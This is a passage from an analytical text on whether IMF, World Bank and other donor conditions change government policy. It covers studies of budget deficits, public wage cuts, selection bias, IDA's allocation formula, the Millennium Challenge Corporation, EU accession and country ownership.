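The instruments explained only about a quarter of the variation in lending, so Easterly accepts that he could have missed a real effect. In the same analysis, he found that countries with the worst policies in the early 1980s tended to move towards the average, however much they borrowed. That is good evidence that policy often would have changed anyway, and anyone who simply compared policy before and after the loans would have credited the loans with the change.

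### Budget deficits in democracies

An average effect near zero could mean that conditional loans never change policy, or that they change it only under some governments. Montinola (2010), in *When Does Aid Conditionality Work?*, argues that they change policy in democracies because democratic governments need the money more.

The argument starts from what leaders must do to stay in office. A dictator who depends on a few generals can satisfy them with a little of the aid and save the rest, perhaps in a foreign bank account. An elected leader has to please millions of people and spends the money as it arrives. If a lender then withholds a payment, the dictator can live off savings, but the elected leader may lose the next election. B in the compliance test is therefore larger for the elected leader. A dictator's B also shrinks with every payment as the savings grow, so years of lending weaken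 the lender's position.

Montinola tested this on 68 countries from 1980 to 1999. She measured reform by the change in the government's budget balance, excluding foreign grants so that the aid itself could not improve the result. On average, more money from the IMF and the World Bank had no clear effect on the balance. It improved the balance by about 5 percentage points of national income in the long run in full democracies, but had no significant effect in autocracies or in countries with intermediate scores on the democracy index.

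Montinola describes those 5 points as the effect of one standard deviation more aid, but they match the model's estimate for a one-unit increase in the logarithm of aid, which means nearly tripling it. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

Selection could produce the same pattern if lenders gave more to democracies that were about to balance their budgets anyway. Nicaragua, one of Montinola's examples of success, signed agreements with the IMF and the World Bank in 1991 and cut its deficit from 20% of GDP in 1990 to 8% in 1996. But its civil war had ended in 1990, so the government could have cut military spending without the agreements.

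To address this, Montinola used instrumental variables, including whether a country had received aid the year before and its population, income and literacy rate. The difference between democracies and autocracies remained, though in three of the four versions it was significant only at the 10% level. Income and literacy are imperfect instruments because richer and better-educated countries may find it easier to balance a budget for reasons unrelated to aid. The instruments passed a standard statistical test, but that test checks whether they give similar estimates, so it would miss a bias they all share.

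The study also measures how much money governments received, which reflects loan conditions only indirectly. Montinola argues that the two lenders nearly always tied their aid to fiscal reform in this period, but her figures cover all their cheap loans, including World Bank loans for projects. Her result still fits with Dollar and Svensson's finding that elected governments were more likely to complete their reforms, and goes further by comparing governments that received different amounts of money.

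### Cuts to public wages that did not last

Studying one kind of condition at a time gives a sharper test. Between 1980 and 2014, about a quarter of IMF programmes, counted year by year, limited public-sector pay or jobs. The rest usually set a ceiling on the total deficit and let the government decide what to cut. Researchers can therefore compare the same country under an IMF programme with and without limits on pay or jobs, which removes many of the differences between countries that borrow and countries that don't.

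Governments cut their public wage bills after the IMF made this a loan condition, but the effect disappeared in the longer run. In 1993 the IMF asked Uganda to remove 65,000 people from the civil service, and Uganda fell 25,000 short. The next year the IMF made the condition binding and raised the total to 150,000, which Uganda achieved. The IMF then dropped the condition, and between 1995 and 1996 spending on public wages rose by 37%. Bolivia's wage bill fell by 3.2% after the IMF added a condition in 1996. The condition ended in 1999, and by 2002 the wage bill was nearly back to its earlier level.

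Some governments may have wanted the initial civil service cuts anyway and asked the IMF to require them. If that explained the cuts, right-wing governments should have received more of these conditions, but they did not, and 56% of the programmes that included one went to left-wing governments. A government's ideology is only a rough guide to what its finance minister wants. The reversals are stronger evidence, because a government that had wanted the cuts would have had less reason to undo them as soon as the IMF stopped requiring them.

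So the temporary cuts were probably additional, and they were temporary for the same reason. Once the IMF drops a condition, breaking it no longer puts any money at risk, so q falls to zero for that policy while C stays as high as before. A lender in this position can sustain the policy only while it keeps both the condition and the loan in place.

The wording of the condition also matters. Egypt's 1991 programme had a target for the total deficit but no condition on wages. Egypt met the target partly by raising energy prices and customs duties, while its wage bill rose by 12%. Tanzania's 1996–99 programme had wage and employment conditions, and its civil service shrank by 8%.

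### The dispute over instruments

Much of the disagreement about the IMF comes from how researchers handle selection. *How to evaluate the effects of IMF conditionality* reviews the main methods and proposes a new one.

One method is matching, which pairs each borrower with a similar country that did not borrow. In Uganda in 1981 and Tanzania in 1983, for example, reserves covered about a tenth of a month's imports, but only Uganda had an IMF programme. A researcher could use Tanzania to estimate what Uganda would have done without the IMF. This works only if the researcher can observe every important difference between them. If Uganda borrowed because its government had already decided to reform, the researcher would wrongly attribute that decision to the IMF. Good matches are also scarce. One study of growth left out 105 of 181 programme years because no comparable non-borrower existed.

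Researchers can also model the decision to borrow and adjust their results for it, but the results depend heavily on how they model it. Adam Przeworski and James Vreeland concluded in 2000 that IMF programmes reduce economic growth. In 2014 Muhammet Bas and Randall Stone reanalysed their data, assuming that governments consider how likely the IMF is to approve a loan before they apply for one, and found that programmes help growth.

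Studies of growth can also disagree for economic reasons. Bird, Qayum and Rowlands (2020), in *The Effects of IMF Programs*, expect more benefit when the IMF lends a lot and other lenders follow than when it lends little and others stay away. They also explain that a programme can shrink the economy at first and raise growth later. A study that stops after two years may therefore find the opposite of one that runs for six.

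Instruments based on political friendship, like Easterly's, measure the effect of the extra loans that countries receive because they have powerful friends. Zaire under Mobutu, for example, received nine adjustment loans despite terrible policies. Lenders tend to ask less of such countries, so Easterly may have measured conditional lending where it was least likely to work. His result is therefore weaker evidence about loans to countries without such friends.

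*How to evaluate the effects of IMF conditionality* proposes an alternative that resembles the instrument Reinsberg and colleagues used to study why programmes break down, but measures pressure on the IMF by the state of its finances. If, when the IMF's resources are stretched, school spending falls more in countries that usually get long lists of conditions than in other countries, the method attributes the difference to the conditions.

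The method, applied to 132 developing countries from 1990 to 2014, estimates that each extra condition reduces government spending on education by 0.05% of GDP. At the average of about 10.6 conditions, the reduction is 0.53% of GDP, or roughly an eighth of typical education spending. A comparison that doesn't correct for selection shows no effect, so the finding depends entirely on the method being right.

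The comparison may be biased because, as with the earlier instrument, a global crisis could hit the countries with long lists of conditions hardest, and their schools would then lose money even if the IMF asked for nothing. Trends in education spending were similar in the two groups, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the main estimate loses statistical significance when the model controls for foreign aid to education, which also shrinks the sample by a fifth. The paper's simulations show that the method is accurate when its assumptions hold, but they cannot show that the assumptions hold for real countries.

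By contrast, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* finds no convincing link between IMF programmes, or the number of conditions, and government health spending. Governments may protect health spending more than education spending, but differences in data and method could easily explain the contrast too.

Easterly's description of the heaviest borrowers does not depend on an instrumental variable, and it shows that repeated loans did not reliably lead to good policy. His estimate that the loans had no causal effect is much weaker. The evidence on public wages is the most convincing sign that a condition can change what a government does, because it compares countries with themselves and because governments reversed the cuts when the condition ended. Montinola's result for democracies is plausible but rests on weaker instruments. There is hardly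 any good evidence that conditional loans produce lasting institutional reform, though few of these studies tested for it. Their effect on growth is still unsettled.

### Critics who think that conditions work

Many of the IMF's fiercest critics think that governments carry out its conditions and that people suffer as a result. *International financial institutions and human rights* describes how lenders did more than threaten to suspend loans to obtain compliance. The IMF, the World Bank and the regional development banks backed each other's reforms. An IMF programme served as a stamp of approval for donors and private investors, and the development banks favoured compliant countries when they awarded project loans. On this account, a government that broke with the IMF risked losing far more than the next tranche, so B was large.

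*The effects of IMF loan conditions on poverty in the developing world* (2022) covers 81 countries from 1986 to 2016. It finds that programmes with structural reforms increase poverty, because the reforms tend to raise unemployment, make basic services more expensive and change pensions and social security. Programmes built around stabilisation targets have less effect on the poor. The paper's explanation is that governments have more freedom to decide how to meet a numerical target.

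The largest estimates of harm concern deaths. In *Structural adjustment programmes and infectious disease mortality* (2022), Nosrati, Dowd and colleagues use an instrumental variable to study 187 countries between 1990 and 2017. They estimate that IMF programmes cause more than 70 extra deaths from respiratory diseases and tuberculosis per 100,000 people, and that privatisation conditions cause more than 90. The effect may be real, but estimates this large are hard to believe at face value. In a typical year in that period, about 800 of every 100,000 people in the world died from all causes, so 70 more deaths from these diseases alone would raise the total by nearly a tenth.

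In their April 2026 Boston University review of the wider evidence, Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques concluded that IMF programmes have become better at raising growth, but that the IMF still underestimates the damage from spending cuts and tax increases. They also found that programmes are associated with more poverty, inequality, deforestation and newborn deaths. They want slower budget cuts and more reliance on raising revenue.

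The selection problem applies to this evidence as much as to the evidence on reform. Crises make people poor and close hospital wards, and countries in the deepest crises may also receive the most conditions. Nearly all studies of child health support the critics, but if those studies share a bias, adding more of them will not remove it.

Critics who blame a loan condition for harm and sceptics who say it did not change policy cannot both be right about the same policy. If a government would have closed a clinic without the loan, the condition caused neither the closure nor the harm that followed.

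### How partial compliance can still do harm

Both can be right about different policies in the same programme. Borrowers tend to meet the IMF's numerical targets more reliably than its structural conditions. A finance minister can meet a deficit target by cutting school budgets in poor districts while leaving the state airline unreformed. The programme then hurts poor families without achieving the reform that economists hoped for.

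Researchers writing in Asia Times argue that borrowers keep broad discretion over how they carry out loan conditions, and that many governments use development loans for political ends. A leader who wants to keep C low will use that discretion to put the cuts on the people least able to resist them, which reduces the burden on the government but not on the country.

Irfan Nooruddin and Joel Simmons found in 2006 that democracies under IMF programmes cut health and education more than autocracies did. Montinola accepts their explanation that democracies spend more on these services in the first place, so they cannot balance a budget without cutting them, whereas an autocracy with few schools would save little by closing them. The democracies in which conditional money seems to reduce deficits most may therefore be the places where the public loses most.

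The studies disagree about which conditions cause harm. The poverty study attributes it to structural reforms and treats the freedom governments have in meeting numerical targets as a protection for the poor. The education results, if anything, suggest the opposite. Numerical targets were associated with lower spending in one of the two versions of the analysis, and structural conditions had no clear effect in either. That freedom probably helps the poor when the government cares about them or needs their votes and hurts them otherwise, but neither study tests this.

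The IMF replies that its programmes protect social spending, often by setting a minimum that the government must spend. Most IMF and World Bank research finds that health spending does not fall under IMF programmes, or even rises. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* partly supports this finding, since it finds no robust fall, but it finds no increase either. The IMF has acknowledged since the 1980s that individual parts of a programme can affect rich and poor differently, although its study at the time found no evidence that programmes as a whole hurt the poor.

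Minimum levels for social spending are a sensible way to stop governments from shifting cuts onto the weak, but governments have met them far less reliably than their deficit targets. If missing the deficit target can stop a loan payment and missing the social spending target usually doesn't, a government that can't meet both will cut social spending.

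## Rewarding countries for policies they already have

By the late 1990s, many economists who studied adjustment loans thought donors should stop paying for promises. Paul Collier, Jan Willem Gunning and two co-authors made this case in *Redesigning Conditionality* (1997), and the World Bank brought it to a wider audience a year later in *Assessing Aid*. The Bank's report claimed that aid raises growth only in countries with good policies, and that aid cannot buy good policies. If both claims are true, donors should take each country's policies as given and send more money to countries whose policies are already good. Economists call this selectivity.

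Gunning (2001), in *Rethinking Aid*, concluded that aid had rarely bought a lasting reform that would not have happened anyway. One of the few exceptions was Mozambique's cashew market, which donors opened up over the government's strong objections. Reversals were far more common. In work with Oyejide and Ndulu, Gunning found that seven of ten African countries had reversed a trade liberalisation, many of them more than once.

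### A stronger threat that may change nobody

A selective donor bases the amount of aid on what the government has already done, so it doesn't have to decide whether to withhold promised money after a breach. q can therefore be close to 1, as it is for a prior action. If the donor reassesses policies every year, q can also stay high after the reform, because a government that reverses it gets less aid the next year.

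Most of the governments that collect the reward probably have a C of zero or less, since they adopted the policies for their own reasons. Suppose a donor has $1 billion to divide among 100 countries, 50 of which already have good policies. If it pays only those 50, each gets $20 million and no government changes its policies. If five more governments reform to qualify, each of the 55 gets about $18 million, and the donor has spent $1 billion to change policy in five countries.

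That money is not wasted, because aid may do more good in well-run countries. In the earlier game between a lender and a government, a loan's help to the population was worth 60 with the reform and 40 without it. Moving the loan from a government that has not reformed to one that has therefore gains 20, even if neither changes its policies. This is the main argument for selectivity.

Collier and his co-authors also hoped that some governments might reform to qualify if they knew the rule. Gunning treats this as a possible bonus and expects two other benefits. Investors take years to believe that a reform will last, and aid that goes only to reformers could help convince them. The prospect of losing aid could also help finance ministers defend a reform, as loan conditions sometimes do.

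A donor can also reward existing policies just to look strict. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?*, an essay by a former UK Treasury official, describes a mission to one of the world's poorest countries, where a large donor chose aid conditions it knew the country had already met. The donor could tell voters at home that its aid depended on performance, and neither side risked failure. Experts still had to fly in to prove that the country had met the conditions.

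### Poor people under bad governments

The most obvious objection to selectivity is that it punishes people for having a bad government. Gunning finds this objection hard to understand, because aid to such governments seldom reaches the poor and may help to keep bad policies going. Donors can also send money to poor people directly.

A model by Christopher Adam and Stephen O'Connell, which Gunning summarises, supports the first part of his answer. In the model, every government cares only about its own supporters. If they are a small share of the population, it spends any extra aid on favours for them. If they are a large enough share, it serves them better by cutting taxes, which encourages investment and helps nearly everyone. Aid to governments therefore does least for growth where a small elite is in charge, and many of the poorest people may live in those countries.

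Collier wanted donors to weigh a country's policies together with the depth of its poverty and how much aid it already receives. He thought even a well-run country could absorb aid worth only about 20% of its GDP, and that the first few million dollars were worth giving even under poor policies. He also estimated that about 75% of the world's poor lived in countries with policies good enough for aid to work. If he was right, a selective donor could still reach most poor people and would have no reason to cut off badly run countries completely.

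*What sort of conditions should there be on aid?* accepts selectivity in principle but argues that its supporters have their priorities wrong. The research these supporters cite also found that aid does the most good in countries with the most poor people. According to the essay, donors would achieve far more by moving money from middle-income countries to the poorest ones than by moving it from badly run countries to well-run ones.

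Gunning worries most that governments and donors will bargain over the ratings. Measuring the quality of a country's policies takes some judgement, so a government that dislikes its rating will dispute it, and the two sides are then back to negotiating over a list of policies that the donor prefers. If a government can raise its rating by persistent arguing, q falls again.

For this reason, Collier and his co-authors suggested rewarding growth, adjusted for bad luck. Suppose a country grows by 1% in a year when the price of its copper exports collapses, and a statistical model estimates that the collapse lowered its growth by 2 percentage points. The donor would then treat its growth as 3%. A government could choose its own reforms, and the donor wouldn't have to approve of them as long as they worked. But the adjustment is only as accurate as the model, and a minister who reforms today may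 be out of office by the time growth picks up.

### Burnside and Dollar's result

The claim that aid works only under good policies relied heavily on one paper by two World Bank economists, Craig Burnside and David Dollar. It circulated for several years before the *American Economic Review* published it in 2000. They divided the years from 1970 to 1993 into six four-year periods and estimated an equation of roughly this form for developing countries:

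growth = a + b₁ × aid + b₂ × policy + b₃ × (aid × policy) + other factors

Aid is measured as a share of GDP. Policy is an index that combines the budget balance, inflation and openness to trade, weighted by how well each predicts growth. In this equation, one more unit of aid raises growth by b₁ + b₃ × policy. If b₁ is zero and b₃ is 0.2, for example, the extra aid adds 0.2 points to growth where the policy index is 1 and 0.6 points where it is 3. Burnside and Dollar found that b₃ was positive and statistically significant in many versions of the equation, while aid on its own had little effect.

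Easterly's *Can Foreign Aid Buy Growth?* (2003) describes how widely this result was used, including in *Assessing Aid* and by the British and Canadian aid ministries. Before a United Nations conference on development finance in Monterrey in March 2002, the *Financial Times* reported an estimate that aid worth 1% of GDP could raise a poor but well-managed country's growth by half a percentage point. That month, President George W. Bush announced a $5 billion increase in US aid for countries with sound policies.

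Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman then repeated the analysis with the same equation, but extended the data to 1997 and filled in observations missing from the original years. With the larger sample, b₃ was no longer statistically significant.

Easterly also found that the result was fragile in the original data. Burnside and Dollar had counted only the grant element of aid. When he used the standard official measure, which also includes cheap loans and subtracts repayments, b₃ lost its significance, even though the two measures have a correlation of 0.93. It also lost significance with other reasonable measures of good policy. The result held with eight-year periods for developing countries as a whole but not for low-income countries alone, and it disappeared with periods of 12 or 24 years.

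These tests weakened the claim that good policy makes aid more effective, but they don't prove that aid works equally well everywhere. Longer periods leave fewer observations, so a real effect is easier to miss. But the larger sample should have made a real effect easier to detect, and a result that depends on the choice between two nearly identical measures of aid is a weak basis for dividing up billions of dollars. Good policy itself was still associated with faster growth over 12 and 24 years.

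Patrick Guillaumont and Lisa Chauvet used a similar equation but added a measure of how exposed each country was to shocks such as bad harvests and falling export prices. The link between aid and policy then disappeared, and aid appeared to work best in the most exposed countries. Gunning would refine this, because later research on 56 countries found that large price falls reduced growth but the risk of such falls alone did not. That would be a reason to send aid after a shock, whatever the country's policies.

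Some separate evidence supports selectivity. Jonathan Isham and Daniel Kaufmann found that World Bank projects earned higher returns in countries with better economic policies. But a government that would have funded a project anyway can spend the money it saves on something else, so the project's return doesn't show what the aid achieved.

### How the World Bank's fund for poor countries divides its money

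The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and very cheap loans to the poorest countries. Seventy-eight countries are eligible, and they want far more money than IDA has, so it divides most of its money by formula. The current formula applies from July 2025 to June 2028.

The formula starts with a rating of each country's policies and institutions. World Bank staff score 16 criteria in four groups, or clusters: economic management, structural policies such as trade, social inclusion, and public sector management, which covers matters such as property rights, budgeting and corruption. IDA (2025) combines these scores with a rating of how well the country's existing IDA projects are going:

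rating = 0.24 × (average of the first three clusters) + 0.68 × (public sector management) + 0.08 × (project performance)

Each country's allocation is then in proportion to

rating³ × population × (income per person)^−0.125

Every country also gets a base allocation of about $20 million a year. The next table shows how much the formula's part of the allocation changes for a country rated 3.0, assuming the country is small enough that its gain hardly affects the others.

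| Change | Effect on the allocation |
|---|---|
| Overall rating 10% higher | +33% |
| Public sector management half a point higher | +38% |
| All three other clusters half a point higher | +12% |
| Corruption criterion alone half a point higher | +7% |
| Trade criterion alone half a point higher | +1.3% |
| Population twice as large | +100% |
| Income per person half as high | +9% |
| Income per person one-tenth as high | +33% |

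A country's income has little effect on how much IDA gives it per person. A country ten times poorer than another gets only a third more per person, about the same as it would gain from a 10% better rating. In November 2026, the Center for Global Development published a post on why the allocation is so insensitive to income, as part of *The IDA22 Replenishment*, its series on IDA's next funding round.

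The table also shows why the formula may do little to persuade a reluctant government. If a country receives $200 million a year through the formula, raising its trade score by half a point would bring in about $2.7 million more a year. The threat to withhold that money is credible, so q is high, because the calculation is automatic once staff have set the scores. But B is tiny, and few presidents would take on a powerful import lobby for that amount. Better public administration would bring in much more, roughly $76 million for half a point across that whole cluster, but it takes years and depends on thousands of officials.

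Because the total is fixed, countries also compete, much as in Svensson's proposed competition for aid. Suppose five countries of equal size and income, each rated 3.0, share $500 million, so each gets $100 million. If one raises its rating to 3.6, its share rises to $151 million and the other four shares fall to $87 million each. If all five raise their ratings to 3.6, each still gets $100 million.

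### How IDA weakened its own rule

IDA now rewards good policy less than it did 15 years ago. The exponent on the rating fell from 5 in fiscal years 2009–14 to 4 in 2015–17, and has been 3 since then, according to *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026), a study plan by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. With an exponent of 5, a country rated 3.6 got about 2.5 times as much per person as an equally poor country rated 3.0. Today it gets 1.7 times as much. IDA made the change to give more to the poorest countries, many of which are fragile or at war and have low ratings.

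The share of IDA's money distributed by the formula has also fallen, from 91.5% in the funding round that began in 2008 to 58.1% in the current one. Most of the difference has gone to special funds for purposes such as regional projects and crises. Another 8.8% goes to countries affected by conflict. IDA can treat a country in intense conflict as if its rating were 2.5, which nearly doubles the formula's allocation for a country with a rating of 2.0. Countries coming out of conflict can get up to twice their normal allocation.

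One would expect a lender facing the Samaritan's dilemma to behave this way. A strict rule would give the least to people in Yemen or South Sudan, and IDA's donors don't want that. They may well be right, because the evidence that aid works better under good policies is fragile, though the evaluators' plan still cites Burnside and Dollar to explain why IDA rewards performance. But every exception for need reduces what a government loses by governing badly.

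Recently, IDA has also withheld money for specific failures. From July 2020, it asked countries with debt problems to complete agreed actions each year, such as publishing their debts, or have 10% or 20% of their allocation set aside. IDA set aside nothing in the first year and a total of 1.2 billion SDR over the next four. It had returned 522 million SDR of this by the end of fiscal 2025, and a government that completed a missed action within a year could still recover its money.

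So IDA can withhold money when a rule requires it. In the current round it has replaced the penalty with a 10% bonus for countries that complete their actions. IDA argues that 10% has proved to be enough of an incentive. That seems optimistic, since 18 of the 61 countries with agreed actions had money set aside in fiscal 2025. That count does include some countries that were allowed to finish late. For countries in the deepest debt trouble, the bonus also puts half as much money at stake as the old penalty did.

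### Did donors become more selective?

When selectivity became fashionable, individual governments gave most of their aid for other reasons. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found that colonial ties and votes at the United Nations explained this aid much better than the recipient's policies did. An undemocratic former colony got about twice as much aid as a democratic country that had never been a colony. Open economies received more than closed ones, but political ties mattered far more. Gunning adds that donors often cut aid to countries whose reforms were succeeding because they wrongly believed that private investors had made it unnecessary.

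Donors then became somewhat more selective. *Political Conditionalities and Foreign Aid* (Faust, Molenaers and Dellepiane, 2013) cites work by Dollar and Victoria Levin on aid between 1984 and 2002, which found that individual governments tended to give more to democracies, while multilateral lenders favoured countries with better economic institutions. Other research summarised in the paper found that governance had only a weak but growing effect on who got aid. Donors differed widely in how selective they were and in what they rewarded.

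IDA followed its own ratings of countries more closely than most donors did. In the funding round that began in 2008, the best-rated fifth of countries received about 2.7 times as much per person as the worst-rated fifth, up from 2.3 times in the previous round. IDA has since twice lowered the exponent on the ratings in its allocation formula, which gives them less weight, so the gap has probably narrowed.

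It is much less clear whether any of this improved policy. The World Bank's evaluators reported in 2009 that countries with higher ratings and larger allocations had made more progress in development. But well-run countries would probably make more progress even without the extra money, so this is weak evidence of the reward's effect.

### The Millennium Challenge Corporation

The $5 billion that President Bush promised in March 2002 led to the best-known test of whether an eligibility rule can get countries to reform. That November the White House announced a new aid agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), which Congress created in 2004. According to Easterly, Burnside and Dollar's equation influenced the agency unusually directly. The MCC would choose countries by 16 published indicators. Three were versions of the policy measures in the equation, and most of the others measured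 the quality of institutions.

At first, a poor country qualified if it scored above the median of its income group on at least half of the indicators in each of three categories. It also had to score above the median on control of corruption. The board of the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) then chose which qualifying countries to offer a large grant over about five years. Outside organisations produced most of the scores, so a government could not easily bargain over them.

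A threshold of this kind creates a much stronger incentive than IDA's formula, but only for countries near the threshold. A government just below it may gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a small improvement, while one far below it gains nothing. A government far above it can let its policies slip a little without losing anything.

*Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2006), by Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc, was an early test. After allowing for general trends, it found that potential recipients improved on about 25% more indicators once the MCC existed than before. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the first few years. A higher score also doesn't always mean a better policy, because many of the indicators rely on the opinions of outside experts, who may have rated a government higher because they noticed it was trying to qualify.

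In *Does Conditionality Work?* (2012), Hannes Öhler, Peter Nunnenkamp and Axel Dreher compared corruption over a longer period in countries that could hope for MCC money and countries that could not. Control of corruption improved in the candidate countries soon after the announcement, before the agency had paid anybody. The effect then weakened, which the paper attributes to growing uncertainty about the timing and amount of aid. Congress never gave the agency anything close to $5 billion a year, and some countries that passed the indicators waited years for a grant.

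Both findings fit the compliance test. Governments responded when they thought passing would bring a large sum, and gradually lost interest as the expected sum shrank. If a country that passes has only a 40% chance of a grant and a country that fails has none, q is at most 0.4, however strictly the agency applies its rules.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told the MCC's staff to expect deep cuts in programmes and jobs. A government that had worked for years to pass the indicators could now lose its grant because of a decision in Washington unrelated to its policies. A selective donor therefore has to convince governments that it will pay those that qualify, as well as refuse those that don't.

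### Joining the European Union

The countries that joined the European Union after the Cold War are the strongest case for thinking that an outside reward can change how a state is governed. Ten countries joined in 2004, eight of them formerly communist, followed by Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 and Croatia in 2013. To join, they had to show that they had stable democratic institutions and a working market economy, and adopt the whole body of EU law.

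Faust and colleagues count EU accession among the few successes of political conditions, along with the Marshall Plan and aid to South Korea. They think such conditions work when the demands are clear and consistent, the reward is large, and the country depends heavily on one dominant donor. Most poor countries deal with many donors that want different things, and none of those donors can offer a reward comparable to EU membership.

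EU membership was extremely valuable to the candidates. It brought access to a large market, the right to work abroad, large subsidies and a vote on European laws. No other organisation offered anything similar, so the best alternative was worth much less.

The EU also withheld the main reward, membership, until candidates had made years of reforms, though it gave them some money along the way. Unlike an IMF borrower near the end of its programme, a candidate could still lose almost all of the reward until it joined.

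The threat to refuse was credible too. Every existing member had to agree to each new one, and none was under pressure to spend a budget by the end of the year. Letting in a badly governed country would also have harmed the members, since it would share their market and vote on their laws. The EU did refuse candidates. In 1997 it left Slovakia out of the first group invited to negotiate because Vladimír Mečiar's government had acted undemocratically. Mečiar lost power after the 1998 election, talks began in 2000, and Slovakia joined at the same time as its neighbours. In March 2005 the EU postponed talks with Croatia because it was not cooperating fully with the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The talks opened that October, after the tribunal's prosecutor reported full cooperation.

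Slovakia's case also shows the limits of even a very large reward. Mečiar did not change course to get into the EU, presumably because governing democratically would have put his own power at risk. The reward may have influenced voters, who could see their neighbours moving ahead, but they had other reasons to want him out of office.

This case has the same selection problem. Many governments in Central Europe wanted democracy and markets for their own sake, and most would have adopted some of these reforms without the EU. Faust and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how much reform the prospect of membership caused. It probably mattered most for detailed changes that few politicians cared about, such as food safety rules or the treatment of minorities, and in countries where supporters and opponents of reform were evenly matched.

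The EU's offer of membership lost influence over Turkey when Turkey stopped believing it would be admitted. Turkey passed major reforms in the early 2000s and began negotiations in 2005, but leaders in France, Germany and Austria openly opposed its membership. If Turkey put its chance of admission at 30% with every condition met and at zero otherwise, q was only 0.3. The reforms slowed and later reversed. Domestic politics had a lot to do with that, but the EU had lost most of its influence by then.

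Once a country joins, the EU can no longer threaten to refuse it membership. The EU has no procedure for expelling a member, and it can suspend a member's voting rights only if all the other governments first agree that the country is seriously and persistently breaching EU values. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary weakened the courts and the independent media, and after 2015 Poland's government took control of judicial appointments. Each government promised to protect the other from suspension. Both countries met the conditions for entry when they joined, but they could not have joined with the policies they adopted later.

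Some of the reforms lasted. Hungary and Poland remained in the single market, and EU courts continued to enforce most of its economic rules. Companies that had built their business on those rules had a reason to defend them. Judicial independence had fewer powerful defenders, and a government had more to gain by attacking it.

The EU tried to keep some influence over Bulgaria and Romania, which had joined before finishing reforms of their courts. It monitored both countries for more than 15 years after they joined, but could no longer threaten to keep them out. The EU eventually put financial pressure on Hungary, and in December 2022 the member governments froze about €6.3 billion of the country's EU funds over corruption and the rule of law. This gave the EU a threat again, though a much smaller one than refusing membership.

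## Fewer conditions, country ownership and payment for results

Few lenders can offer anything as valuable as EU membership, and the IMF and the World Bank were never going to stop lending to every country with bad policies. From the late 1990s they tried to make ordinary conditional loans work better. They asked governments to write their own reform programmes and promised to attach fewer conditions. The World Bank and some donors also began to pay for results instead of policies.

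### Strategies written by the borrower

Ownership is the degree to which a government wants the reforms for its own reasons. In the compliance test, C is low, and perhaps negative, for a government that owns a reform, so even a weak threat is enough to make it comply.

In 1999 the two lenders began asking low-income countries to write poverty reduction strategies. Each government would consult its citizens and write a plan covering several years, and the lenders would base their programmes on it. The aims were stronger country ownership, more attention to poverty and closer collaboration, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Independent Evaluation Office Announces Release of Report* (2004). A heavily indebted country also needed at least an interim strategy to qualify for debt relief, and normally had to carry out a full one for a year before the relief became irrevocable.

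The Evaluation Office, which operates independently of the IMF's management and Board, reviewed the approach after five years. According to the IMF's *Staff Response to the Independent Evaluation Office Report* (2004), the review's main findings were that ownership had improved, more people had taken part in writing the strategies, and the plans were longer-term than earlier ones.

But debt relief gave governments a strong reason to write whatever would get a strategy accepted. Staff of both institutions assessed each one, and at first their boards had to endorse it. Frances Stewart and Michael Wang reviewed 30 of the strategies in *Do PRSPs Empower Poor Countries and Disempower the World Bank, or Is It the Other Way Round?* (2003) and found no fundamental departure from the policies of earlier adjustment programmes. Governments may have learned to write what lenders wanted. Finance ministers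 may also have come to agree with the lenders, or countries with high inflation and no reserves may simply have had few options. The text of a strategy can't show which of these explanations is true.

In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors and recipients made ownership the first of five principles for aid, and donors promised to draw their conditions from the recipient's own strategy whenever possible. The signatories measured ownership by counting the countries that the World Bank rated as having a sound "operational" development strategy, so a country could score well because the World Bank approved of its plan. Even so, only 37% of the 76 countries rated in 2010 passed, against a target of 75%, according to the OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011).

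The IMF's 2002 guidelines make the borrowing government mainly responsible for designing its programme and the IMF responsible for the conditions. That division is hard to maintain because IMF staff still draft a blueprint before they meet the government.

### How to tell whether a government means it

Ownership is easy to define and hard to observe. The IMF's 2018 review accepts that no single indicator captures it and uses several proxies.

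One way to measure country ownership is to ask IMF staff. About half of the IMF's mission chiefs, who lead the negotiating teams, and resident representatives rated ownership as high or very high, and a third called it moderate. They helped negotiate the programmes, so they are hardly neutral judges of whether the government wanted them.

Another proxy for ownership is whether the government finished the programme. The share of completed programmes had fallen since the previous review, and the share that went off track midway had roughly doubled. IMF staff took this as a possible sign of moderately weaker ownership, but their own statistical analysis found that a country's institutional capacity was crucial to completion. To explain failures, IMF staff cited weak capacity and a lack of ownership, while borrowing governments mostly cited shocks and other surprises. It would also be circular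 to infer ownership from completion and then use ownership to explain completion.

Lenders have also treated prior actions as a sign of commitment. In the 2018 review, programmes that began with more prior actions were less likely to be completed. The prior actions probably didn't cause the failures, because the IMF demands more of them from governments whose commitment it already doubts. But they evidently didn't make those governments committed.

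In case studies, programmes with high ownership, such as Jamaica's in 2013, usually built on the country's own reform plan. Jamaica also had a national committee to oversee progress. Where programmes collapsed quickly, the IMF's papers had contained little about national plans. These cases suggest that ownership helps, but it is easy to see commitment in a programme already known to have succeeded.

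The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found in 2007 that governments complied and continued the reforms only when both the economic team and the ministries in charge of each measure wanted them. This fits Kenya's maize trade, where the Treasury wanted reform and the agricultural ministries could block it. The office also found that some governments had asked the IMF for particular conditions to help them at home.

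Ownership also raises the same problem as selectivity. When a government wants a reform more, the reform is more likely to last, but the loan is less likely to have caused it.

### Seventeen conditions a year

In September 2000 the IMF began a campaign, known as streamlining, to cut its structural conditions. The managing director told staff to concentrate on measures critical to a programme's macroeconomic objectives, and the Board endorsed the principle in 2001. Staff had tended to include any measure they thought good for the country, even if the programme could succeed without it. In their reply to the 2007 evaluation, IMF staff called streamlining a change of mindset, from comprehensiveness to parsimony.

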